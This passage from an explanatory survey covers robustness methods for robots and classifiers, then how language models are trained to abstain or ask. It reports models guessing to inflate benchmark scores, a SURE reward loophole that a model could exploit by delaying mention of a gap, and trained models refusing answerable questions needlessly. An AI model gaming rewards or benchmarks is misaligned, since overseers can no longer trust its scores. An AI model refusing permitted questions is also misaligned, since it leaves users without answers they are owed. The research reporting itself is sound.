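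The training objective is an average, so the result depends on how often each setting appears. Suppose a fast gait earns 10 points on dry ground and loses 20 on ice, while a slow gait earns 6 on both. If a tenth of the simulated paths are icy, the fast gait averages 7 points, so training produces the fast gait. If half are icy, it averages −5, so training produces the slow one. A robot with a memory can do better than either gait alone by starting slowly and speeding up if its feet don't slip.

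In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) proposed that a model trained in a simulator with enough variety may handle the real world as one more variation. They trained a network to locate simple objects on a table using only simulated pictures. The pictures were crude, with random colours and checker patterns on every surface and varied lighting, camera positions and clutter. On 480 real webcam images, the network's estimates were off by about 1.5 cm on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation.

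Two years later, a team at OpenAI applied the method to a robot hand. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019), an algorithm adjusted the ranges automatically. Training started with one simulated environment, calibrated to the real hand. The algorithm repeatedly set one parameter, such as the size of the cube, to the edge of its current range and tested the policy there. It widened the range if the policy did well and narrowed it if the policy did badly.

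The clearest evidence comes from an easier task, in which the hand turned a block to a series of requested positions, up to 50 in a row. A policy trained with manually chosen ranges averaged 42.5 successes in simulation but 2.7 on the real hand. One trained for the same time with automatically widened ranges averaged 40.5 in simulation and 13.3 on the real hand, so the simulation scores did not predict which policy would work better in reality.

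After months of training, the best policy completed the cube's hardest test sequence in 2 of 10 trials. Ordinary software worked out the moves, and sensors inside the cube reported how far each face had turned. When cameras had to supply that information, the robot hand completed none of the 10 trials. It kept working for at least several moves when it wore a rubber glove or had some of its fingers tied together, although training had included neither condition.

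A system that is robust under one set of conditions can also become less reliable when those conditions change. Akkaya and colleagues retested an older block-turning policy on their robot hand after changing the hardware and the simulation, and its average number of successes fell from 18.8 to 4.0.

### How wide should the variation be?

Widening the training ranges too far can reduce performance. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared three sets of ranges for a walking robot and measured how far its forward speed strayed from the commanded speed. The typical error was 0.35 m/s with narrow ranges, 0.20 m/s with intermediate ones and 0.27 m/s with wide ones. The wide ranges made the robot too cautious in ordinary conditions.

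A range that contains the true value can also be of little use if training almost never draws values near it. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) describes an earlier bound on how much performance a policy can lose when it moves from simulation to reality, but with uniform ranges this bound grows roughly with the cube of the number of candidate simulators. Doubling that number makes the bound about eight times larger, and so less useful. The paper studies fitting the distribution that training draws from to recorded data from the real system before training. Developers often do something similar informally. They calibrate the simulator to the real machine, as *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) explains, and then randomize around the calibrated values.

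For vision, the method also assumes that the randomized features do not affect the right answer, as *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) states explicitly. Randomizing wall colours teaches a network to ignore them, but randomizing the colours of traffic lights would teach it to ignore whether a light is red.

### Teachers that see more than their students

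A policy with a memory can work out some hidden conditions from its own experience, but learning to do this by trial and error is slow. *Privileged learning* makes it easier by first training a teacher that sees everything in the simulator. Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, used it on ANYmal, a four-legged robot weighing about 44 kilograms:

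1. In simulation, reinforcement learning trains a teacher policy. The teacher knows the exact height of the ground around each foot, the friction and the contact forces. It condenses this information into a short list of numbers, l̄, and uses it to choose an action, ā.
2. A student policy receives only what the real robot can sense about its own body, such as joint angles and tilt, over a stretch of the recent past. The student walks through the simulated terrain. In every state it reaches, the teacher computes what it would have done there.
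3. Training adjusts the student to reduce (ā − a)² + (l̄ − l)², where a and l are the student's action and its own version of the list.
4. The developers put the student on the real robot without further training.

The student, not the teacher, walks during the second step so that it learns to recover from its own mistakes. It can partly reconstruct the teacher's list from how the ground affects its joints. A foot that stops early has probably hit a step, and one that slides is on something slippery. The survey *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) compares this to building a belief state from past measurements. However, the squared error makes the student learn an average, so it may not distinguish "probably a low step" from "either flat ground or a high step".

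The simulated ground was always rigid, but the real robot walked through mud, snow, rubble, thick vegetation and running water, and completed four 60-minute missions in a DARPA competition without a failure. It also climbed steps of up to 13.4 cm with an extra 10 kg on its back, a load that training had never simulated. The robot had no camera, so the appearance of mud could not affect it. Mud did make its feet slip, sink or stick, but some of those effects probably resembled slips and early contacts from training.

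The method cannot recover information that the system has no sign of before it must act. Lee and colleagues say that their robot will walk off a cliff if someone commands it to, because it learns about the ground only by touching it.

### When the student should not copy the teacher

In the tiger problem, a teacher that sees the tiger opens the other door at once. A student that copies the teacher but cannot see the tiger learns to open each door half the time, which loses 45 points on average. The student would do much better to listen first, but the teacher never demonstrates listening because it has no need to. *RAIL* (2026) explains more generally that a student cannot match its teacher when two states look the same to the student but the teacher acts differently in them. The resulting errors can lead the student into unfamiliar situations from which it cannot recover.

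*Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024) therefore trains the teacher and student together and penalizes the teacher for actions the student cannot reproduce. Another remedy is to let the student learn from rewards as well as from the teacher, so that it can learn that looking or listening helps. *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* (Zhang, Klemm and colleagues, 2026) does this with a four-legged and a two-legged robot. Its students also receive a map of the ground with an uncertainty value for each point, so ground hidden behind an obstacle appears as uncertain instead of flat.

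Recent robots that learned in simulation and then walked in the real world without further training have done well, although the tests are small:

- *SOLO* (2026) reports that a humanoid student walked 1.5 km outdoors, over stairs, slopes and grass, without a reset or physical help. An operator steered it with a joystick.
- In *HC2Robot* (2026), a humanoid completed three increasingly hard courses of stairs, gaps and slopes in 20, 19 and 17 of 20 attempts. The courses combined familiar kinds of terrain in new ways.
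- In *RPL* (2026), a humanoid crossed a 50-metre course in both directions in 6 of 10 attempts. One misstep ended an attempt.
- *SSR* (2026) describes a humanoid crossing perforated floors, a slippery trolley and movable pallets, none of which it had met in training.

As with the test at 20 hospitals, even 20 successes in 20 attempts are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 14%. Success in simulation can be a poor substitute for more real trials. In *Hiking in the Wild* (2026), a humanoid robot's policy trained without the method's special treatment of stair edges descended simulated stairs in 99.82% of attempts but real stairs in only 6 of 10. The full version succeeded in 99.95% of simulated attempts and all 10 real ones.

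### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training, which researchers call *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), minimizes the average error. *Distributionally robust optimization* (DRO) minimizes the worst average error over a set 𝒬 of possible future distributions:

min<sub>θ</sub> max<sub>Q∈𝒬</sub> E<sub>(x,y)∼Q</sub> [ ℓ(θ; x, y) ],

where ℓ is the error of the model with weights θ on input x with correct answer y. In *group DRO*, 𝒬 contains every possible mixture of some known groups. The worst mixture consists entirely of the group with the highest error, so training simply minimizes that group's error.

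Suppose the hospital's records are 90% adults and 10% children, and the developers must choose between two triage programs:

| | Error on adults | Error on children | Average error | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 2% | 30% | 4.8% | 30% |
| Program B | 5% | 8% | 5.3% | 8% |

Ordinary training chooses A and group DRO chooses B. If children later make up more than 12% of patients, B also has the lower average error. B's error stays at or below 8% for any mixture of these adults and children, but that limit may not hold for children with a new disease.

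*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) tested the method on pictures of birds. Waterbirds usually appeared in front of water and landbirds in front of land, so a network could score well by using the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. Ordinary training reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on the worst combination of bird and background.

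Group DRO alone is often not enough. On celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognize blond hair and blond men were rare, group DRO and ordinary training both scored 41.1% on the worst group. A large network can fit every training picture almost perfectly, so its training error is close to zero in every group and group DRO has little left to improve. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a strong penalty on large weights, which stops the network from memorizing. Group DRO then scored 84.6% on the worst group of birds and 86.7% on the worst group of faces, while average accuracy fell by about one point. The same penalty lowered the accuracy of ordinary training on both of these worst groups.

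A developer who cannot identify the groups can let 𝒬 contain all distributions near the training one. For example, if each case may count up to ten times as much as in the training data, the worst average error is the average over the tenth of cases with the highest error. But that tenth may be an implausible mixture of cases, and training for it can make the model too pessimistic. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also warns about groups with many wrong labels. The error on these groups stays high whatever the model learns, so training may concentrate on fitting the wrong labels.

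### Looking for what stays the same

*Invariance methods* use data from several domains, such as several hospitals, to find relationships that hold in all of them. Suppose urgent patients wear red wristbands in one hospital and blue ones in another, but low blood pressure is a sign of urgency in both. A program should then rely on blood pressure and ignore wristband color. *Invariant risk minimization* (IRM), introduced in 2019, looks for features on which the same simple classifier is the best one in every training domain, in the hope that it will also be the best in a new domain. If all the training hospitals use red wristbands for urgent patients, a rule based on wristband color and one based on blood pressure fit the data equally well, and IRM cannot distinguish between them.

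Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared such methods under equal conditions. Their testbed, DomainBed, has seven collections of images, including PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. They trained on all but one domain, tested on the remaining one, and gave every method the same number of attempts to find good settings. After training 45,900 networks, they concluded that carefully implemented ordinary training matched or beat the special methods. On PACS, ordinary training scored 85.7%, while the best earlier published result was 84.5%.

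Part of that gain over published results came from a larger network and from random cropping and recolouring of the training images, which is a simple form of domain randomization. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also note that some earlier papers did not explain how their methods' settings were chosen, so those settings may have been tuned to the test domain. They argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

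Later results are similar. On PACS, *Domain Generalization Guided by Large-Scale Pre-Trained Priors* (2024) reports 86.2% accuracy for ordinary training, 85.4% for IRM and 86.3% for CORAL, which makes the statistics of the features match across domains. These differences are about as large as those between repeated runs. Li, Gouk and Hospedales offer an explanation in *Finding lost DG* (2022). They derive a bound on the error in a new domain that depends on the model's complexity, and suggest that the methods differ mainly in how they trade complexity against fit to the training data. They recommend adding a complexity penalty to ordinary training and setting its strength by leaving out one training domain at a time.

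One test shows that group DRO and IRM can both fail even when the domains differ in the right way. The task is to classify handwritten digits in two colours, where the colour predicts the correct answer well in two domains and in reverse in a third. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports accuracy on the reversed domain after training on the other two: 21.1% for ordinary training, 21.5% for IRM and 21.2% for group DRO, all far below the 50% expected from a coin toss. Group DRO's failure is expected, since no mixture of the two training domains reverses the colours. The colour was more reliable in one training domain than in the other, which could in principle have led IRM to discard it, but in practice did not. The paper's own method scored 59.9%, so it is possible to do better than chance on this task.

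### Does broad pretraining produce extrapolation?

Starting from broadly pretrained models has greatly raised scores on DomainBed. Pretraining may have given the models features that carry over to new cases, or the pretraining data may have included cases like those in the test.

In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) studied CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions from hundreds of millions of examples. They measured how closely the pretrained model already associated each test image with its correct label, then trained it further on domains other than the one being tested. Accuracy was close to perfect on images with a strong initial association and could be almost zero on those with a weak one. The newest training methods did no better than older ones on the weakly associated images, though some beat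 a model trained on the test domain itself on the strongly associated ones.

The further training therefore taught the models little that they had not already learned in pretraining. The implications for pretraining are less clear. If success depended on having seen a nearly identical picture, an image's similarity to the closest pretraining image should predict accuracy well. Teterwak and colleagues found that it predicted accuracy only weakly, which counts against the simplest version of the familiarity explanation. They make no claim about how the strong associations arose, so some may be successful generalizations from quite different images. But they also cite 2025 work showing that performance depends substantially on whether the pretraining data include the test domain.

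To settle the question, researchers would have to remove a kind of image from the pretraining data, train the model again and compare the two models. This is expensive, and outsiders cannot do it for a commercial model. For a hospital, the distinction matters most with a new disease, because no existing data includes it.

### Robot foundation models under small changes

*Vision-language-action models* are pretrained models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. On LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks such as putting an object in a drawer, the best of these models succeed almost every time. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) varies seven aspects of these tasks, including the camera angle, the robot's starting position, the lighting and the wording of the instruction. The official rules, described in *DIVA* (2026), bar models from training on any of the 10,030 variants.

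*RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a model called ABot-M0 fell from 96.75% on the original tasks to 80.03% on the variants. The table compares its results with those of the models in *JevVLA* (2026) and *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026):

| What changed | *RoboSeed* | *JevVLA* | *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's starting position | 61% | 66% | 66% |
| Camera angle | 66% | 76% | 70% |
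| Wording of the instruction | 84% | 81% | 80% |
| Background | 94% | 87% | 93% |
| Lighting | 95% | 88% | 98% |

*Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* explains that a model can ignore a new background because the correct movement stays the same, while a new camera angle or starting position changes which movement goes with what the camera shows. It tries to reduce the effect of these camera and position changes by expressing movements relative to what the robot currently sees.

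Another model, in *ΔWAM* (2026), had the best overall result in its comparison, at 87.8%, without the large-scale pretraining on robot data that several competitors used. But it scored only 60.9% when the camera moved, about 15 points below the best competitor. A model with a high overall score can therefore have a serious weakness, which makes the camera score important for a factory that plans to move its cameras.

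Training on the right kind of variation helps a system handle more situations. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) randomized five features of simulated training scenes separately. Varying the camera position and table height improved success on a real robot the most. Varying the lighting and background helped modestly alone, and more in combination with the other two.

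### Generating rare cases

Developers can also create cases that ordinary data lack. Lee and colleagues used an algorithm to find simulated terrain that the robot could cross between 50% and 90% of the time, so that the ground stayed difficult but passable throughout training. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) similarly trains language models that use software tools on examples that include misspelled requests, temporary service failures and irrelevant tools.

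Learned world models can now generate whole scenes for training driverless cars. Wayve's GAIA-2, from 2025, generates video as several car cameras would record it, for a chosen road layout, weather and traffic movement. In early 2026, Waymo described a world model that also generates lidar data (distances measured by laser). Developers can use such models to train a car to respond to a child running out from behind a van without endangering anyone.

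A convincing video is weak evidence that the events in it unfold correctly, though. If a generator's training data include no Onewheels, its videos may show a rider braking in the wrong way, and a car trained on them may learn the wrong response. Real data therefore remain important. *Physical AI* cites a 2025 study by Maddukuri and colleagues in which adding simulated data to real data improved the performance of real robots by 38% on average. With little real data, success rose two- to sevenfold, but the gains levelled off unless the amount of real data grew too.

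Generated cases also make rare events more common in the training data than in the real world. Suppose a moving shadow is 100 times as likely when a child is about to run out as when nobody is there. If a child runs out in one of every 100,000 such places, the shadow raises the probability to about 0.1%. If a child runs out in a tenth of the training scenes, a car that learns those frequencies will estimate the probability at about 92% and brake for almost every shadow. Developers can correct this by giving each generated case less weight, but they need an estimate of how rare the event is.

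### Adapting during use

Training cannot determine which conditions a system will face once deployed, but a system with a memory can infer them as it operates. Akkaya and colleagues tested this in 10,000 simulated trials of a robot hand flipping a cube. The hand took about 1.6 seconds longer on its first flip than on later ones, which took about 4 seconds. When the researchers erased its memory, it slowed down and then recovered. When they disabled a random joint, it failed more often at first and less often later, though it never fully compensated for the loss. Using only the contents of the memory, a simple classifier correctly predicted whether the cube was larger than average more than 80% of the time.

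The hand's neural network weights stayed fixed throughout, and only its memory changed. Its ability to adapt came from training under many different conditions, so it may not extend to changes very different from those in training.

Other methods change a model's weights during use. Tent (2021) adjusts an image classifier to make its predictions on incoming images more confident. This can help when the images are darker or blurrier than the training images, because the right categories have not changed. If the images show a new disease, the same adjustment can increase the classifier's confidence in a wrong diagnosis, and without feedback it cannot correct the mistake.

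### Which gap does each method fill?

| Method | Missing information it can make up for | What it cannot make up for |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | The value of a quantity that the simulator can vary, such as friction | An effect that the simulator lacks and nothing in it resembles |
| Privileged learning | A hidden condition that leaves traces in the sensor readings | A danger that leaves no trace until it is too late |
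| Group DRO | The future proportions of known groups | A group missing from the training data |
| Invariance methods | Which regularities depend on the place | A regularity that held in every training domain and then fails |
| Broad pretraining | Objects and settings missing from the developer's own data | Anything the pretraining data taught poorly or not at all |
| Generated scenarios | Experience of rare events that somebody can describe | Events that nobody thought of, or that the generator gets wrong |
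| Adaptation during use | Which conditions hold at the moment | Errors that produce no feedback |

Most of these methods address gaps in what a system observes or knows about the world. None can supply a detail that only the user knows, such as the patient's age, but a system can learn when to ask for it.

These methods all help only to the extent that the variation in training resembles the variation the system meets later. The similarity has to be in what the system should do, which is why a robot that had practised only on rigid ground could cross mud. The hospital could train its program on invented diseases with random combinations of symptoms. The program might then learn that falling blood pressure is urgent whatever the cause, and recognise the urgency in a patient with an infection that nobody has described yet. But it would still send home a patient with a new disease that kills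 without changing any of the readings.

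## How can language models be trained to abstain or ask?

Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns the most reward, so a language model learns to guess if guessing scores better than admitting ignorance. In experiments from 2026, changing the reward partly fixed this. The models abstained much more often when information was missing, but they also refused some questions they could have answered.

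### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students taking an exam. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p points on average, which is never less than the 0 points for saying "I don't know".

Suppose two models know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. One says "I don't know" to the other 30 and scores 70. The other guesses, gets 6 right and scores 76. The second model ranks higher, although it has made 24 false statements and the first has made none. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine grade answers this way. Greater knowledge would reduce the problem but not remove it, because some questions are impossible to answer, as Kalai and colleagues point out in a summary for OpenAI.

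The alternative is to subtract points for errors. Choose a confidence threshold t, and let a wrong answer lose t/(1 − t) points, a correct one earn 1 and "I don't know" earn 0. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t).

This is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. A model that maximizes its score should therefore answer only when its probability of being right exceeds the threshold.

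At t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. An answer with a 60% chance of being right scores an average of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so declining is better. An answer with a 90% chance scores an average of 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, so the model should give it. Under this rule, the cautious model in the example still scores 70, but the guessing model scores 76 − 24 × 3 = 4.

### Does stating the threshold help?

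Kalai and colleagues propose adding the confidence threshold and penalty to the instructions of existing benchmarks, a format now known as an *open rubric*. The right threshold depends on the use, and is higher for a medicine dose than for a quiz question. Without a stated threshold, a model has to compromise between uses. If the threshold is included in the question, a single model could in principle do best at every threshold.

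In practice, models follow such rules poorly. The 2026 version of the paper, in *Nature*, tested the rule on four frontier models. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored worse than a program that never answers. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models kept giving wrong answers even when the stated penalty far outweighed the possible reward.

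Moon then tested whether a rise in abstention shows that a model is applying the threshold. The main experiment used 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, and 1,000 factual questions. For 500 of these questions, Moon added a line telling the model to reply only with an answer or "I abstain". At a threshold of 0.75, this raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point, so the models were responding to the offer of abstention and hardly at all to the threshold.

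Poor self-knowledge cannot fully explain this. In another test, Moon showed the models a candidate answer, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, they averaged 0.04. The frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to the threshold, so these figures may not apply to larger systems. The figures do show that evaluations should vary the threshold, because a high abstention rate at one setting is not evidence that the model is weighing its confidence against the penalty.

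### From a scoring rule to a training reward

Reinforcement learning can use the same scores during training. For each question, the model generates a group of responses, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely.

Suppose the model generates eight responses to one question under the 0.75 rule. Three are correct (+1 each), two are wrong (−3 each) and three are abstentions (0 each). The average is −0.375. Relative to that average, each correct answer gets +1.375, each abstention +0.375 and each wrong answer −2.625. The five answers together get −1.125 and the three abstentions +1.125, so training makes the model more likely to abstain on this question. It should abstain here, since only 60% of its answers were correct, below the 75% threshold.

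The method needs the responses in a group to vary. If all eight abstain, they get the same score and training has nothing to reinforce, so a model that always abstains may stay that way. For the same reason, a model that never abstains cannot learn to. Moon cites work by Che and colleagues (2026) in which training collapsed into constant abstention.

Results for factual questions have been mixed. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained Qwen3-14B with a rescaled version of this reward. They varied the size of the comparison groups and the thresholds used in training, but no variation gave a consistent gain. The training was small, with 504 questions and 252 updates per run, so the result does not rule out success with a larger budget.

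They had more success when they left the answering model unchanged and trained a separate copy, the selector, to judge whether each answer was correct. On the quiz questions of TriviaQA, replacing a filter based on the original model's own estimate of its correctness with the selector raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among the answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second set of questions, NQ-Open, the selector beat the filter but still scored worse than never answering, because its judgments did not carry over well enough from one set of factual questions to the other.

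One model may not need to handle every threshold. Moon cites Mohamadi and colleagues (2025), who found that a single model responded only weakly when told the penalty for a wrong answer, while models that were each trained for one penalty did well when that penalty was high. A hospital that has decided how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer could train a model for that ratio alone.

### Judging the question before solving it

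Gu and colleagues trained models to abstain when a question leaves out something necessary. Because the untrained models had often noticed such a gap and answered anyway, the method, *Judge-Then-Solve*, makes the model decide first whether the question can be answered:

1. The model examines the information given, checks whether it is sufficient, and writes "answerable" or "unanswerable".
2. If it has written "unanswerable", it must stop reasoning and abstain. Otherwise it solves the problem.
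3. Supervised training on 1,091 examples teaches this format.
4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for keeping to the format, for acting consistently with its judgment, and for the result.

The model earns 1 point for its final response if it abstains on an incomplete question or correctly answers a complete one. It loses 1 point if it abstains on a complete question, and any other answer earns 0. An adjustment of at most 0.1 points discourages long reasoning that ends in an unsupported answer.

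These numbers imply a threshold too. Let q be the probability that the question is incomplete, and p the probability of answering correctly if it is complete. Leaving out the small adjustment for length, abstaining earns q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 on average, and answering earns (1 − q)p. Abstaining is better when

q > (1 + p)/(2 + p),

which lies between one half and two thirds. The rule concerns only missing information. If the model is sure that a question is complete but has no idea of the answer, guessing costs it nothing and abstaining loses a point. This reward would not teach a model to admit that it doesn't know somebody's birthday.

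Gu and colleagues compared the method with a prompt asking the model to check for missing information and with plain reinforcement learning that rewarded only the result. They trained mostly on mathematics problems and tested on mathematics, history, science and medical questions.

| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B: abstained on incomplete questions | Same model: correct on complete questions | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking: abstained on incomplete questions | Same model: correct on complete questions |
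|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18.6% | 91.8% | 21.1% | 97.5% |
| Prompt only | 52.7% | 89.1% | 65.8% | 94.0% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 52.7% | 90.3% | 63.6% | 96.1% |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.5% | 86.8% | 72.4% | 93.4% |

After the full training, both models abstained more than 99% of the time once they had noticed a gap. Almost all the remaining failures came from gaps they missed. The Qwen model noticed barely more gaps with the method than with the prompt (72.9% against 72.8%), so the method's advantage came from getting the model to act on the gaps it noticed. A hospital that could not afford to retrain this model would get most of the benefit from the prompt. Gu and colleagues ran each training setup only once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

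### Stopping when the gap is found

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) starts by comparing reasoning models with people. The 83 participants in its study spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. Reasoning models tended to write more when the question was unanswerable, even though they had usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning. As in AbstentionBench, models without reasoning training were better at abstaining.

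Their reward, called SURE, penalizes reasoning that continues after this point:

r = 0.5 + 0.5 · a − 0.5 · (n − k)/n.

Here a is 1 if the model responded correctly, by answering or abstaining as appropriate, and 0 otherwise. The reasoning has n sentences, and sentence k is the first to mention that information is missing. Suppose a model first mentions the missing information in sentence 5, writes 15 more sentences and then abstains. It earns 1 − 0.5 × 15/20 = 0.625. If it had abstained after sentence 6, it would have earned about 0.92.

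A model could also earn the full 1 point by writing 19 pointless sentences and mentioning the gap only in the twentieth. Tsvilodub and colleagues checked for this loophole. In three of their four models, the first mention of the gap stayed in about the same place while the reasoning after it got shorter. In the fourth, the first mention moved earlier. The formula still has the loophole, so a developer who trains a stronger model for longer should repeat the check.

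The four models had 4 to 8 billion weights. The abstract gives an average improvement in abstention of 14.7%, while the results section gives 17.5 percentage points. SURE made reasoning 44% shorter and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by about 3 points. A simpler reward, which rewarded accuracy and penalized length, shortened reasoning much more but lowered that accuracy by 9 points. Rewarding accuracy alone also improved abstention and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by only 2 points. The evidence for SURE is therefore stronger on efficiency than on abstention.

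### Rewarding honest confidence

A model can attach a probability to its answer instead of choosing between answering and abstaining, and the user or the surrounding software can then apply whatever threshold suits the case. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani et al., 2025) uses a reward that encourages the model to state its confidence honestly. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that score and the stated confidence.

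If the true probability of being right is p, the average reward is

p − [p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²].

The average reward has a slope of 2(p − c) with respect to the model's stated confidence c, where p is its probability of being right, so the reward is highest when c = p. A model that is right 60% of the time gets an average reward of 0.36 if it states 60% confidence, but only 0.20 if it states 100%. When c = p, the average reward is p², so the model can still increase its reward by finding better answers. Damani and colleagues report better calibration with no loss of accuracy.

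However, calibration can fail when the questions change. Moon used TriviaQA to convert models' estimates of their own correctness into calibrated probabilities, then applied a threshold to these on PopQA, another set of factual questions. At a threshold of 0.75, this worked worse than offering the models "I abstain" as a reply.

### Training a model to ask

Neither of the experiments on missing information shows whether a model can learn to ask good questions. Gu and colleagues treat a statement that more information is needed as abstention, and Tsvilodub and colleagues count a request for clarification the same as "I don't know". Such a reward doesn't train a model to find out which detail would help.

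A better reward for asking a question is the improvement that the reply makes to the final result, minus a penalty for the interruption. Suppose the scoring rule has a threshold of 0.75, so that a wrong answer loses 3 points, and each question loses 0.1 points. A chatbot that is 60% sure of a dose should decline to answer, for a score of 0. If asking the patient's age would make it 95% sure, its expected score for answering would be 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.80, so the question earns 0.80 − 0.1 = 0.70. If the chatbot were already 95% sure and the reply would make it 97% sure, its expected score would rise by only 0.08, which is less than the penalty, so it should answer without asking.

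In training, a simulated user has the missing details. The developer can run each conversation with and without the question and credit the question with any difference in the outcome. Andukuri and colleagues (2024) used a related approach in *STaR-GATE*, repeatedly training a model on the questions it had asked that drew replies making a high-quality final response more likely. After two rounds, a judge preferred the trained model's responses to the original's on 72% of tasks. The simulated users answered from written profiles, so the result does not show how the model would handle a patient who misunderstands the question.

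Kamiński and colleagues traced most of the remaining difficulty to how models use the replies to their questions. Rewarding the final result can in principle train models to use replies as well as to ask questions, whereas rewarding only the asking cannot.

### What happens inside the model

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers or abstains, using ten models from five families with 3 to 14 billion weights. Just before a model writes its first word, it has a score for every word it could write. The researchers subtracted the highest score for a word that begins an abstention from the highest score for any other word. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of this margin matched whether the model went on to answer or abstain.

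The researchers then attached an adjustable dial to each component and trained the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. In one run they also added pressure to turn every dial fully up, and in another, fully down. The dials on components that mattered resisted the pressure in one of these runs. These components made up about 5% of the total in the typical model.

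Components that promote answering were concentrated in earlier layers. On unanswerable questions, the push towards answering built up through roughly the first 80% of the layers. The push towards abstention took effect only after that, and was often too weak to outweigh the earlier push. When the researchers strengthened the abstention components up to threefold, they mostly replaced one kind of error with another. The rate of answering unanswerable questions fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but the rate of refusing answerable ones rose from 32.0% to 41.5%.

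A small classifier that read the activity of these components chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more than the models' own margin, and cut needless abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. A classifier that read the same number of randomly chosen components did no better than the margin, so the selected ones contain useful information. But a published method that reads a model's full internal activity reached about 79%, so a developer may not need to find these components first.

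Removing the answer-promoting components mainly turned abstentions into answers, whereas the proposed mechanism implies that models should have abstained more. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these components also help models distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions.

### Needless refusals

The small losses on complete questions matter because most questions in use may be complete. Suppose 50 of 1,000 messages to the hospital's chatbot lack a vital detail. At the rates Gu and colleagues measured for the DeepSeek model, the original would abstain on about 9 of those 50 and the trained version on about 44. The trained version would also abstain on 7.6% of the other 950, or about 72 messages, so most of its abstentions would be unnecessary.

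Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after a refusal. If the message goes to a nurse, nurses spend 72 extra minutes on messages and the hospital avoids about 35 unsupported answers. If the patient gives up, the refusal does much more harm. The training data can make this worse, because a model may learn how often to abstain as well as when. In the data for SURE, about 60% of the questions were unanswerable, far more than a typical service would receive.

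### Gaps that training did not include

Judge-Then-Solve gives the best evidence of transfer, since a model trained mostly on incomplete mathematics problems also abstained on incomplete questions in other subjects. However, both sets of questions had the same kind of gap, a necessary fact missing from the text. SURE's training and test questions came from the same collections, and its prompt warned the model that information might be missing. Neither study shows what happens when a user refers to the wrong film, or when a drug label covers only some interactions.

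Small changes to a prompt can stop a model from abstaining as it was trained to. Moon trained OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, to follow stated thresholds for when to answer. The model did not consistently apply thresholds that were absent from its training, and it stopped abstaining when Moon added a single line to the prompt. When Moon trained a version on four thresholds instead of two, it answered less often as the threshold rose but still failed the test Moon had set in advance.

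### Do people prefer a confident answer?

Developers also train models on ratings of which response people or other models prefer. If raters favour confident answers, this training weakens the effect of a penalty for errors. Suppose their preference adds half a point to every confident answer under the 0.75 rule. Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever p − 3(1 − p) + 0.5 > 0, which lowers the confidence threshold from 75% to 62.5%.

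There is some evidence that preference training makes models more overconfident. Moon measured overconfidence on multiple-choice questions as the average probability that a model gave its chosen option, minus its accuracy. Overconfidence was 9.3 percentage points higher after preference training. This does not show that users' tastes caused the rise, because the preference data may not reflect what ordinary users want. But developers who train a model to abstain should measure abstention again after any later preference training.

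## What should a deployed system do when it does not know?

Unlike a chatbot, which can abstain and wait for the user's next message, a driverless car that cannot tell what is ahead of it is still moving. It has to do something, and even braking carries some risk.

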